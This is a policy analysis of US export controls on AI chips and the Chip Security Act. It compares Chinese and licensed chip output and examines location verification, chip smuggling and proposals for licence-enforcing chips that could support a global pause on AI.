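Huawei's processors are the best evidence that the controls slowed China. In 2020 Huawei and Apple were the first two customers for TSMC's 5 nm process. The newest Huawei phone processor in the 2026 teardown was made on a process about 18 per cent less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. Fortune (2026) puts SMIC and Huawei about five years behind TSMC. Huawei produces about 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia, and Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to controls on memory and lithography. Software has also been a problem. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

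Chinese toolmakers provide the best evidence on the other side. Their share of Chinese factories' equipment purchases rose from about 10 per cent to 35 per cent in three years, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Naura, the largest, earned 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. Since the end of 2025, the government has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers. Huawei has also had to develop its own chip-design software. Its chairman, Eric Xu, cites Huawei's own data to claim that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

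Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, well before these controls, so the controls cannot account for all of the toolmakers' growth. The toolmakers are also weaker than their sales suggest. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies, including Naura, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Chinese companies' share of lithography purchases was only 18 per cent, mostly for older processes and packaging.

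The two sets of evidence are compatible. The controls have reduced the number and quality of accelerators China can make, and have probably increased the share of the work that Chinese companies do themselves. The first effect matters more for a soft pause in the next few years, because it keeps the share outside the regime small. The second will matter more if Chinese factories overcome their shortages of memory and tools.

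The controls also moved Huawei's production from TSMC to SMIC, where only Beijing can impose a licence check. If Huawei were still one of TSMC's largest customers, it would probably make far more accelerators than it does now, but a rule on TSMC could require the check in every one.

### Nvidia's sales to China

The United States and China both now restrict Nvidia's sales to China. The United States collected a 25 per cent tariff on H200s by having them pass through the country on their way to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing was accepting fewer and fewer deliveries before Nvidia stopped sending them, according to Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026).

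AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November and did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia still had US approval for the sales when it stopped them (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). According to Faisal, Washington was still allowing H200 exports case by case in early December.

The last quarter's sales of $2.4 billion were large compared with Chinese chip production. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would buy 80,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Huawei makes the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s in an average quarter this year. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong in November equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the whole year, and neither H200s nor Huawei's chips enforce licences.

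Congress may soon ban sales of accelerators as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would impose the ban and give Congress 30 days to block export licences for other advanced chips. Banks got the Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December the AI Overwatch Act, like the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, received final approval for inclusion in the version that both chambers will vote on.

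### Whether a sales ban undermines a mandate

A licence check restricts only the chips that contain it, so a complete ban on chip sales to China would leave all of China's new computing outside the regime. Suppose China makes the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s a year without the check, and American companies could sell it the equivalent of another 2 million with the check. If those sales went ahead, a pause would stop about 65 per cent of China's new compute, compared with none under a ban.

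However, the 1.1 million Chinese-made chips would keep running in both cases. Selling licensed chips would make a pause more effective only if the imports reduced Chinese production. They probably would not at first, because Huawei already sells all it can make. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. Until a pause began, the sales would also nearly triple the computing power China added each year, which the bill's supporters want to prevent.

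The ban could do more harm to a mandate over a longer period. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia give Huawei money for new production and help it find faults in its software. Epoch AI describes a possible flywheel in which Chinese AI companies adapt their models to Ascend and Huawei improves its chips in response. If China owned few licensed chips, it would also lose much less in a pause and have less reason to negotiate over one. Beijing can see this advantage too, so it may refuse licensed chips even if Congress allows the sales.

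The ban and the mandate for licence-enforcing chips fit together less well as policies, but their timing could align. If the ban became law in late December 2026 and lasted exactly 18 months, it would expire in June 2028, about when the first licence-enforcing chips would be ready on CNAS's shortest estimate. Congress could then replace the ban with permission to sell only those chips.

### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

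Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres. A worldwide mandate would put a licence check in new chips there, whoever rented them, so a pause would stop those chips too. The United States would not need Beijing's cooperation to pause this part of China's computing.

US policy is moving towards keeping Chinese companies off these chips. BIS's November rule restricts how much computing power foreign data centres can supply to Chinese companies. According to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, the rule was the government's first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The AI Overwatch Act also has a provision on remote access.

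A licence check could not replace these rules, because a licence identifies a chip, not the customer using it over a network. But BIS could combine the two by letting Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power only on chips that enforce licences. Those companies would then have a legal alternative to Huawei that could be switched off during a pause. An outright ban would leave them with less computing power now and more reason to pay for Huawei's expansion.

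Huawei may sell unlicensed chips to other countries. It is exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Huawei's production stays the same, exports would not increase the share outside the regime, but they would give more governments chips that keep working in a pause. The United States has some legal means of discouraging buyers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology without permission to design or make them.

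### Unlicensed factories in other countries

A country that wanted to make unlicensed accelerators would need at least four or five years. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a process it had already mastered in Taiwan. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips, aims for mass production in 2027, with technology from IBM and billions of dollars from the Japanese government. TSMC built a factory in Kumamoto, Japan, in less than three years, but that factory uses older processes.

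These projects all had access to foreign tools and expert help. A government that openly planned to evade a mandate would have to get lithography machines from the Netherlands or Japan, or from China, which has hardly any of its own to spare. If the Dutch and Japanese refused export licences for such a factory, it could not make competitive accelerators. If they granted them, the factory could be ready by the time the mandate made a 90 per cent cut possible, which might not be until the early 2030s even if the mandate were adopted now. Governments would therefore need to restrict the tools when they adopted the mandate, several years before they could use it.

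For now, a new factory inside China is a more realistic threat than one in a third country. Hua Hong is already receiving SMIC's process, its engineers are experienced, and the Chinese government wants it to succeed.

### A licence check that answers to Beijing

Huawei could build a licence check into its Ascend chips and give the signing key to the Chinese government, and Beijing could order it to do so. Nobody has published evidence that Huawei has done this. The technology would be no harder for Huawei than for Nvidia, since Huawei designs both the chip and its firmware.

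Beijing would gain little from licence checks in chips used in China, where it can already order a data centre to shut down. It would gain more from checks in exported chips, which would give it influence over AI computing in countries such as Malaysia or Egypt. Buyers there would then have the same reason to distrust Huawei's chips that China gave for distrusting the H20.

Chips with a Chinese key would still count towards the outside share in a pause that China opposed. But if China agreed to a pause, both sides could stop signing licences on the same day without redesigning their chips first. China would also have engineers who understood licence enforcement and could help design a shared system. Other countries would, however, want to inspect the Ascend chips for a hidden second key.

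### How much Chinese output would defeat a mandate

If the makers bound by a mandate add *L* of compute a year, makers outside it account for a share *s* of the total when they add *L* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). A 99 per cent cut is therefore impossible if Chinese makers stay above *L* ÷ 99 a year, and a 90 per cent cut is impossible if they stay above *L* ÷ 9. The table compares these limits with projections based on Epoch AI's work.

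| Year | Licensed makers' output, in H100s | Limit for a 99% cut | Limit for a 90% cut | Projected Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 34 million | 340,000 | 3.8 million | 1.1 million |
| 2028 | 150 million | 1.5 million | 17 million | 1.5 million |
| 2030 | 300 million | 3 million | 33 million | 18–28 million |

The 2028 row assumes that Nvidia makes nearly 100 million H100s' worth of chips and keeps about its present share. It counts only Chinese accelerators with Chinese HBM, 65 per cent of which goes to Huawei. The Chinese figure is therefore probably too low, since chips with slower memory provide more than 40 per cent of Huawei's compute this year. Epoch AI also modelled a scenario it considers implausible, in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply to it. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100s' worth of chips, still below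 the limit for a 90 per cent cut.

For 2030 the table uses Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory and assumes that output elsewhere doubles in two years. Chinese makers would then produce 6 to 9 per cent of new compute. If output elsewhere did not grow after 2028, they would produce 11 to 16 per cent, and a 90 per cent cut would eventually become impossible. Huawei has since announced faster improvements to its chips. Somala and Bye (2026) took these into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still expected Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

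Chinese production is therefore already too high for a mandate without China to meet Buterin's deeper target of 99 per cent, but such a mandate could probably still meet his 90 per cent target for the rest of the decade. Governments should worry if Chinese output approaches 4 million H100s a year while output elsewhere stays near its present level, or 17 million by 2028.

A much lower figure is enough to defeat a pause meant to stop the most advanced training everywhere. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days needs about 290,000 H100s, or perhaps twice that much peak computing power on Ascend chips because of their weaker software and networking. China's 2026 output alone could support nearly two such runs at once, if the government gathered the chips in a few places. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as MIRI's researchers estimated, a year-long pause that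 excluded China could cut the world's AI compute by 90 per cent and still leave a Chinese company in the lead.

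## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which Congress could pass this month, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, which would help US officials find smuggled ones. It would not make chips check a licence or let anyone switch them off. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 accelerators into China in 2024 and 2025, on top of those that Chinese companies make or buy legally. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

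Smuggling is hard to measure because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. US prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models of the total, but their estimates depend on how much smuggling has gone undetected. The total is twice the known amount if half is undetected, and ten times the known amount if 90 per cent is. The figure of 450,000 could therefore be far too high or far too low.

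If each smuggled chip matched an H100, 450,000 of them would have made up about 3 per cent of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025, too little to undermine a 90 per cent cut. But somebody who gathered them all in one place could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 65 days.

### The bill's progress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Congress record lists four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, including Bill Foster of Illinois. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, S. 1705, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The U.S. Congress record gives the vote as 42 to 0.

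Huizenga offered a further revision, dated 28 June, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is probably the best guide to what the final law would contain.

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott cleared the Act for inclusion in the defence bill, his first sign of support for it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported on 4 December that leaders might release the final text within days. Until both chambers vote, the terms could change or the Act could be dropped. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied Congress to remove another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

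Anger at Nvidia has probably helped the Act this year. At a hearing on 3 December, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling, sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. It also mentions his brief absence as chief executive, which had ended by 30 November, when *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) described him as newly reinstated.

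### How the requirements have changed

The bill before the U.S. Congress in May 2025 was short and fairly strict. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every advanced AI chip have location verification before it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The June 2026 text gives the department more time and more choice.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
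|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | BIS's advanced AI chip categories | Only chips designed or marketed for data centres |
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year |
| Permitted methods | Any feasible technique that verifies location | Audits, company attestations, pings, or another method Commerce accepts |
| Reports of diversion | Commerce must require them from holders of export licences | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
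| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

Most of the loosening of the Act's requirements happened in the first few months. In July, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed on-site audits and company certifications to count as security mechanisms. By late August, an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had extended the deadline to a year.

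Passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) show that the version the committee passed in March 2026 also had the one-year deadline and allowed audits. That version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations to Congress. If Commerce recommended weak checks, the law would not require stronger ones.

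If the president signed the June text on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by 18 July 2027, propose rules by 16 September and finish them by 20 December. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, thinks some of the bill's deadlines are too long given how soon very capable AI might arrive. But Commerce may act before the deadlines, and BIS's November rule shows that it can move much faster.

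The June text covers fewer chips than the original. BIS's categories include some gaming cards, but the new definition exempts products not designed or marketed for data centres. It also exempts central processors and most network switch chips.

Company attestations could cover many of the chips that remain. An American cloud company could certify that it has accounted for every chip in its foreign data centres, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them, including during repair and disposal. If Commerce accepted the certification, a company such as Microsoft might need no other check. Commerce could still require pings or inspections for a small foreign operator, because the Act lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies.

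Rehman also criticises the provision for "periodic" audits, because inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice so that owners can't prepare for the visit. The text does not rule out surprise audits, so Commerce could require them in its regulations.

Under the 2025 bill, a company with an export licence had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The June text would instead let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of a forbidden destination, after allowing time for repairs. This would catch more cases, since a missing chip fails the check even if nobody has seen it in China, but Commerce could decide not to require any reports.

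The June text gives Commerce broader power to collect information about exported chips. Both versions let Commerce verify the chips' location and ownership and keep a register of where each one is and who uses it. The 2025 bill let Commerce demand information for the register only from companies with permission to export the chips. The June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, which could help officials trace a chip through several resellers.

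Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. It would first have to conclude that its other export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips the Act does not cover, and send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before issuing the waiver. American chipmakers would probably ask for this waiver if Huawei began to export accelerators in large numbers.

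### What a ping can prove

Ping-based verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server near the chip's declared location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server records how long the exchange took. As in Petrie's licence requests, the random number prevents an old reply from being reused, and the signature identifies the chip.

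No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the signed reply returns after 10 ms, the signals have travelled at most 3,000 km in both directions, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. The general rule is:

greatest possible distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The chip is usually much closer than this. Light travels through optical fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run in a straight line, and the routers and the chip need time to process the message. Suppose a chip is 300 km away along 450 km of cable. The round trip through the cable takes 4.5 ms, and if processing adds 2.5 ms, the reply arrives after 7 ms. This shows only that the chip is within 1,050 km. The server cannot safely subtract the usual delays, because a smuggler might use a faster connection to make a distant chip look close.

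No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the owner can always delay it. This is enough in places such as Singapore, which is more than 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland. A chip that replies to a Singapore server within 13 ms cannot be on the mainland. Seoul is a little under 400 km from the nearest part of China, so the reply would have to arrive within about 2.5 ms. Regulators would need reliable servers close to the data centres in South Korea, and even closer to those in northern Vietnam.

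Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about 0.2 ms. Such a check can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but it would not detect chips being moved to another data centre across town.

GPS is more precise, but a smuggler can fake it more easily. For this reason IAPS, a Washington think tank, preferred timing checks in its 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and thought them precise enough to enforce export controls. Timing checks still depend on the secrecy of the chip's key. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a small computer near the server, and that computer would answer the pings while the chip worked in China. He could also disconnect the chip. BIS would learn that it had stopped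 answering, but would have to find out whether it had been smuggled, had broken down or had lost its network connection.

### Cost and benefit

CSET compared five methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. It judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

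CSET would let companies use any method that meets the criteria. The Act sets a looser standard. Faisal says the Act requires location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET does not consider inventory software secure enough. An attestation from a cloud company also depends heavily on that company's honesty and record-keeping. So the quality of the checks would depend more on Commerce's regulations than on the Act.

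CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions to compare how many diverted chips the two qualifying methods would find relative to their cost. Physical inspections did not beat pings in any scenario. A regulator can ping a chip often at little extra cost, whereas each inspection takes staff and travel. CSET therefore recommends pings as the main method, supplemented by inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

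Detecting smuggling, which these simulations measure, does not automatically prevent it. BIS would still have to investigate, which it already struggles to do using trade records, intelligence, tips and overseas visits. Feldgoise expects location checks to give BIS more leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He thinks BIS should aim to break up large smuggling rings, since it cannot stop every shipment.

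A chip in an approved location may also be serving a customer whom export controls are meant to exclude. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could all pass a location check. This is a strong objection to treating the Act as a complete export policy, but the checks could still be useful against smugglers. BIS's November rule and the AI Overwatch Act deal with remote access separately.

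Supporters also want the checks to allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more sales, which allow more smuggling. If BIS could verify where chips were, it could approve more sales at the same risk. The June text would require Commerce to consider easing export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but would not require it to ease them. CNAS proposed a similar bargain for licence-enforcing chips.

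### Whether chip companies can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster's word alone would not settle the matter, because he is a sponsor of the bill.

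Nvidia's own software, Fleet Intelligence, is better evidence. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It estimates location from the server's operating data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Something close to the ping method is therefore already in large-scale use, so it is hard to defend calling the basic technology "potentially infeasible".

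But 100,000 chips is less than 2 per cent of the accelerators that Nvidia is expected to sell this year, and their owners presumably have little to hide. A smuggler would try to defeat the software, and nobody has published a test of how well it resists such attempts. Nvidia's plan to make the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds goes well beyond the optional tools it was defending in August 2025, but the company gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The plan also leaves out other foreign owners, such as universities and telephone companies.

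Independent researchers have also considered the checks practical for some time. A summary of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that companies could add timing checks with software alone, at fairly low cost. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several kinds of verification that the United States could introduce in about a year, the period the June text allows. The main remaining technical doubt is whether the checks would be secure against a determined smuggler.

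### What the Act would leave out

A chip that failed its location check would keep running, because it would not require authorisation to compute. BIS might receive a report, investigate the owner and refuse the exporter's next application. An attacker who broke the location system could not use it to shut down data centres. The risk of such a shutdown is the main security objection to licence-enforcing chips.

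The 2025 bill came closer to an off-switch. It would have required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included slowing or disabling them. Commerce would also have had to study workload verification, or checking what kind of computing a chip does. If Commerce had found such mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them in exported chips within two years of finishing the study. With the same signing date of 20 December 2026, that could have happened by the end of 2029.

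The June text mentions neither method. It still requires a study of how to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, due by the end of 2028 and updated in each of the next three years. Commerce could choose to require the improved mechanisms it identified in the first study by the end of 2030.

The Act also differs in other ways from the mandates that Buterin and CNAS have in mind. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. It also does not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, so it would not put Petrie's security blocks into new chips. Foundries such as TSMC would have no duties unless they also designed the chip. The Act would not apply to any chip inside the United States.

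These clauses limit what the Act itself directs Commerce to do, but they do not forbid a kill switch. Another clause preserves Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and BIS could already try to use those powers to make licence enforcement a condition of export.

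## Whether location checks lead to licensing that could pause AI

A chip that can prove its location already has several of the parts it would need to check a licence, so the Chip Security Act could be a first step towards chips that could pause AI. But in a location check, the chip sends proof to a server, which can only raise an alarm if the proof is missing. A licence check works in the opposite direction, because the chip needs proof from a regulator and stops without it.

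### The steps in between

The table shows one route from a chip that can identify itself to a chip that several governments jointly control. All the readiness ratings except the first come from Ansari.

| Step | What it can reuse | What it needs that the step before did not | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | Nothing | A secret key in each chip, and firmware that only the manufacturer can sign | On sale in the H100 |
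| Location check | The secret key | Trusted servers near the data centres | Near-term |
| Report on use | The secret key and attestation | Signed records covering every chip in a training run | Needs research |
| Metering of computation | The chip's performance counters | A count that the owner cannot reset | Needs research |
| Expiring licence | The meter, the signed firmware and a register of chips | A regulator's public key that nobody can replace, and a chip that stops by default | Needs research |
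| Authorisation by several parties | The licence check | Several keyholders, and rules for when they disagree | Speculative |

The location check requires little beyond software and servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in all. The higher figure would buy about 400 accelerators at $30,000 each. Ansari quotes a lower estimate from the IAPS study, less than $1 million over several years for several dozen servers.

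A usage report would let a developer prove, without showing anyone the model, that a training run stayed under an agreed limit, for example. This would rely on the chip's protected mode, which hides work from the machine's owner but lets others verify it. According to Ansari, the H100's protected mode does not cover work spread over several chips, and large training runs use thousands. Nvidia has suggested adding multi-chip coverage in a later generation.

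The H100 also has counters that record its operations, and RAND's researchers suggested using them as a meter, with a maximum set by a licence. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest kind of meter. He would use them for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and reserve the sealed guarantee processor for international agreements.

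The fifth step is the first that can stop a chip. In RAND's version of offline licensing, a chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. If every AI chip in the world worked this way, letting all the licences lapse would cut their computing power by 99 per cent, the larger of Buterin's targets.

A regulator could skip several of these steps. Petrie's firmware licence doesn't use the chip's location or any report on its work, and Buterin's weekly signature needs a clock instead of a meter. Location checks would mainly help by giving regulators a register of chips and getting owners used to chips that respond to an outside server.

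Location checks would help less with the security of licensing, because the two checks have different weak points. A location check depends on keeping the chip's key secret, though Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising the chip by a hardware fingerprint instead. This method identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. A licence check can work without a secret in the chip, but it fails if someone can replace the regulator's public key or route the chip's work around the check. Engineers could improve location checks for years without solving either of these problems.

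Location checks come closest to licensing in geofencing, or region locking, which restricts where a chip works. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the methods for doing this as mature. If a chip already contacted a server every day, Nvidia could probably add region locking in firmware by making the chip wait for a signed reply. This would be a small technical change but a very large political one, and the lock would have the same weaknesses as any other firmware check.

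### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's security blocks are the most detailed design for building the licence check into the silicon. Each block lets the chip run only while it has a valid licence, which must be renewed. Petrie chose this because nobody can reliably send a stop command to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

At each renewal, the regulator must sign a random number from each block. The circuit that checks the signature makes up most of the block and uses about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator may need only 70 transistors.

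The numbers are 128 bits long, so owners have almost no chance of reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block's licence was renewed twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion numbers. The chance that a new number would match any of them is about one in 10<sup>25</sup>.

The blocks take up little silicon, but they produce a lot of data. Each number is 16 bytes, so 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes at every renewal, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 16 gigabytes. Petrie gives a lower figure, about 10 kilobytes a chip, which would fit a design with several hundred blocks. He acknowledges that owners of data centres without internet connections may worry about other data being sent out with the numbers. The worry is reasonable because random numbers look just like encrypted data. Somebody who had tampered with the chips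 could smuggle out a one-terabyte model over 63 renewals of 16 gigabytes each.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few for a block that must also resist tampering, judging by the space such protection takes up in smartcards and payment terminals. If a hardened block needed five times as many, 10,000 blocks would occupy 2.5 per cent of an H100 instead of 0.5 per cent. Designers could instead use 2,000 blocks and stay at 0.5 per cent. Either option would probably be acceptable, though fewer blocks would mean less work for an attacker.

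Petrie suggests repeating the blocks and also mixing several kinds, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the rest. Ansari expects that even a government with specialised laboratories could not afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about a government secretly changing the design or the manufacturing process, which would affect every chip in a production run.

Nobody has manufactured the blocks or tested them against a physical attack. Petrie also warns that they could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

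### How far the research has got

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness, from "currently deployable" ones, which already exist as products or working prototypes, to "speculative" ones, which are only concepts. Inspections, cloud companies' records and export controls are currently deployable. Software location checks are "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no new science. Off-switches, on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing all "require R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype.

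Ansari based these ratings on his reading of published work, without surveying engineers, and chose the more cautious rating where his sources disagreed. Chip companies may have made more progress in secret. His account of off-switches relies heavily on Petrie's paper, so the two are not independent evidence that the design would work.

Control by several parties is speculative, though cryptography is not the main obstacle. A security block could probably check three signatures one after another with the same circuit. But Petrie leaves approval by several parties to future work. Ansari found no prototype and lists open questions about who would hold the keys, what would happen if one holder did not respond, and how long approval would delay the work. Aarne and Petrie have proposed answers for an agreement with China, but nobody has tried them.

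Time may be the bigger obstacle. Ansari takes CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds four years for the chips to spread, for a total of six to eight years or more. He thinks chipmaking may stay concentrated enough for a mandate until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Both dates are rough guesses, but they leave little room for delay.

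Waiting for the first study of stronger mechanisms under the Chip Security Act would use up some of that time. If the president signed the act this month, Commerce's study would be due at the end of 2028. If chip designers began hardware work only then, the first licence-enforcing chips would be ready between mid-2030 and the end of 2032, on CNAS's estimate. With an outside share of 5 per cent and growth of 2.6-fold a year, a 90 per cent cut would become possible between late 2033 and early 2036, about two years later than if the work began now. Supporters of a pause therefore have a strong reason to fund prototypes without waiting for the study. Ansari similarly advises governments to fund the research before they pass laws that depend on it.

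### Why one step could lead to the next

The argument that the Act would lead to licensing is based on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make some later choices easier and others harder. The Act would allow BIS to build a register of exported chips and their users. It would also put the term "chip security mechanism" into US law, with a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. A later Congress that wanted licence checks could use the same register and definition.

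The required studies could also help. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of June 2026, the Commerce Department would have to identify research that could make the mechanisms more robust, and incentives to promote it. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each anti-tampering protection at scale. Designers of licence checks need that estimate, and nobody has published a good one.

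Suppliers would also change their practices. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia already plans to make foreign neoclouds use its tracking software. GeoComply, which sells location checks, co-wrote a paper with ASF in favour of the Act, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. Companies like this would gain from wider requirements and could lobby for them. IAPS wrote more generally in its 2024 study that location features "could unlock new governance mechanisms for regulators".

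Two older American mandates show that such steps do not always follow. In 1994 Congress required telephone networks to be open to police wiretaps. The police used wiretaps constantly and wanted more of them, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband and many internet phone services at the request of the FBI and other agencies. No agency depended on the V-chip, which lets parents block television programmes, and that mandate did not spread in the same way. In 2008 Congress ordered the commission to study more advanced blocking technology, including for other devices. The commission reported in 2009 but never required any of this technology.

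The wiretap law is probably the better comparison, because BIS would use location checks constantly. But BIS would ask for features that help it catch smugglers, such as stronger chip identities, clearer signs of tampering and perhaps a way to disable stolen chips. A way to disable stolen chips would lead to CNAS's kind of licence, which lets the United States refuse to license individual chips abroad. It would not lead naturally to Buterin's identical signatures for every chip. It would also leave out the chips in American data centres, and no US agency is asking for a way to switch those off.

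### What the Act's backers say they want

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, the campaigning arm of a group that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, says it does not want an off-switch in this law. In *The Chip Security Act*, it responds to Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware with "Neither do we". It supports a software update that would locate a chip to within about 50 miles. The chip would keep working normally if moved, and the software would not reveal what the chip was computing. The group says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which overstates the relevant clause.

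The group's other main argument is that the Act would help the United States keep its lead over China in AI supercomputing capacity. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* puts the US share of the world's capacity at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Neither document mentions a pause.

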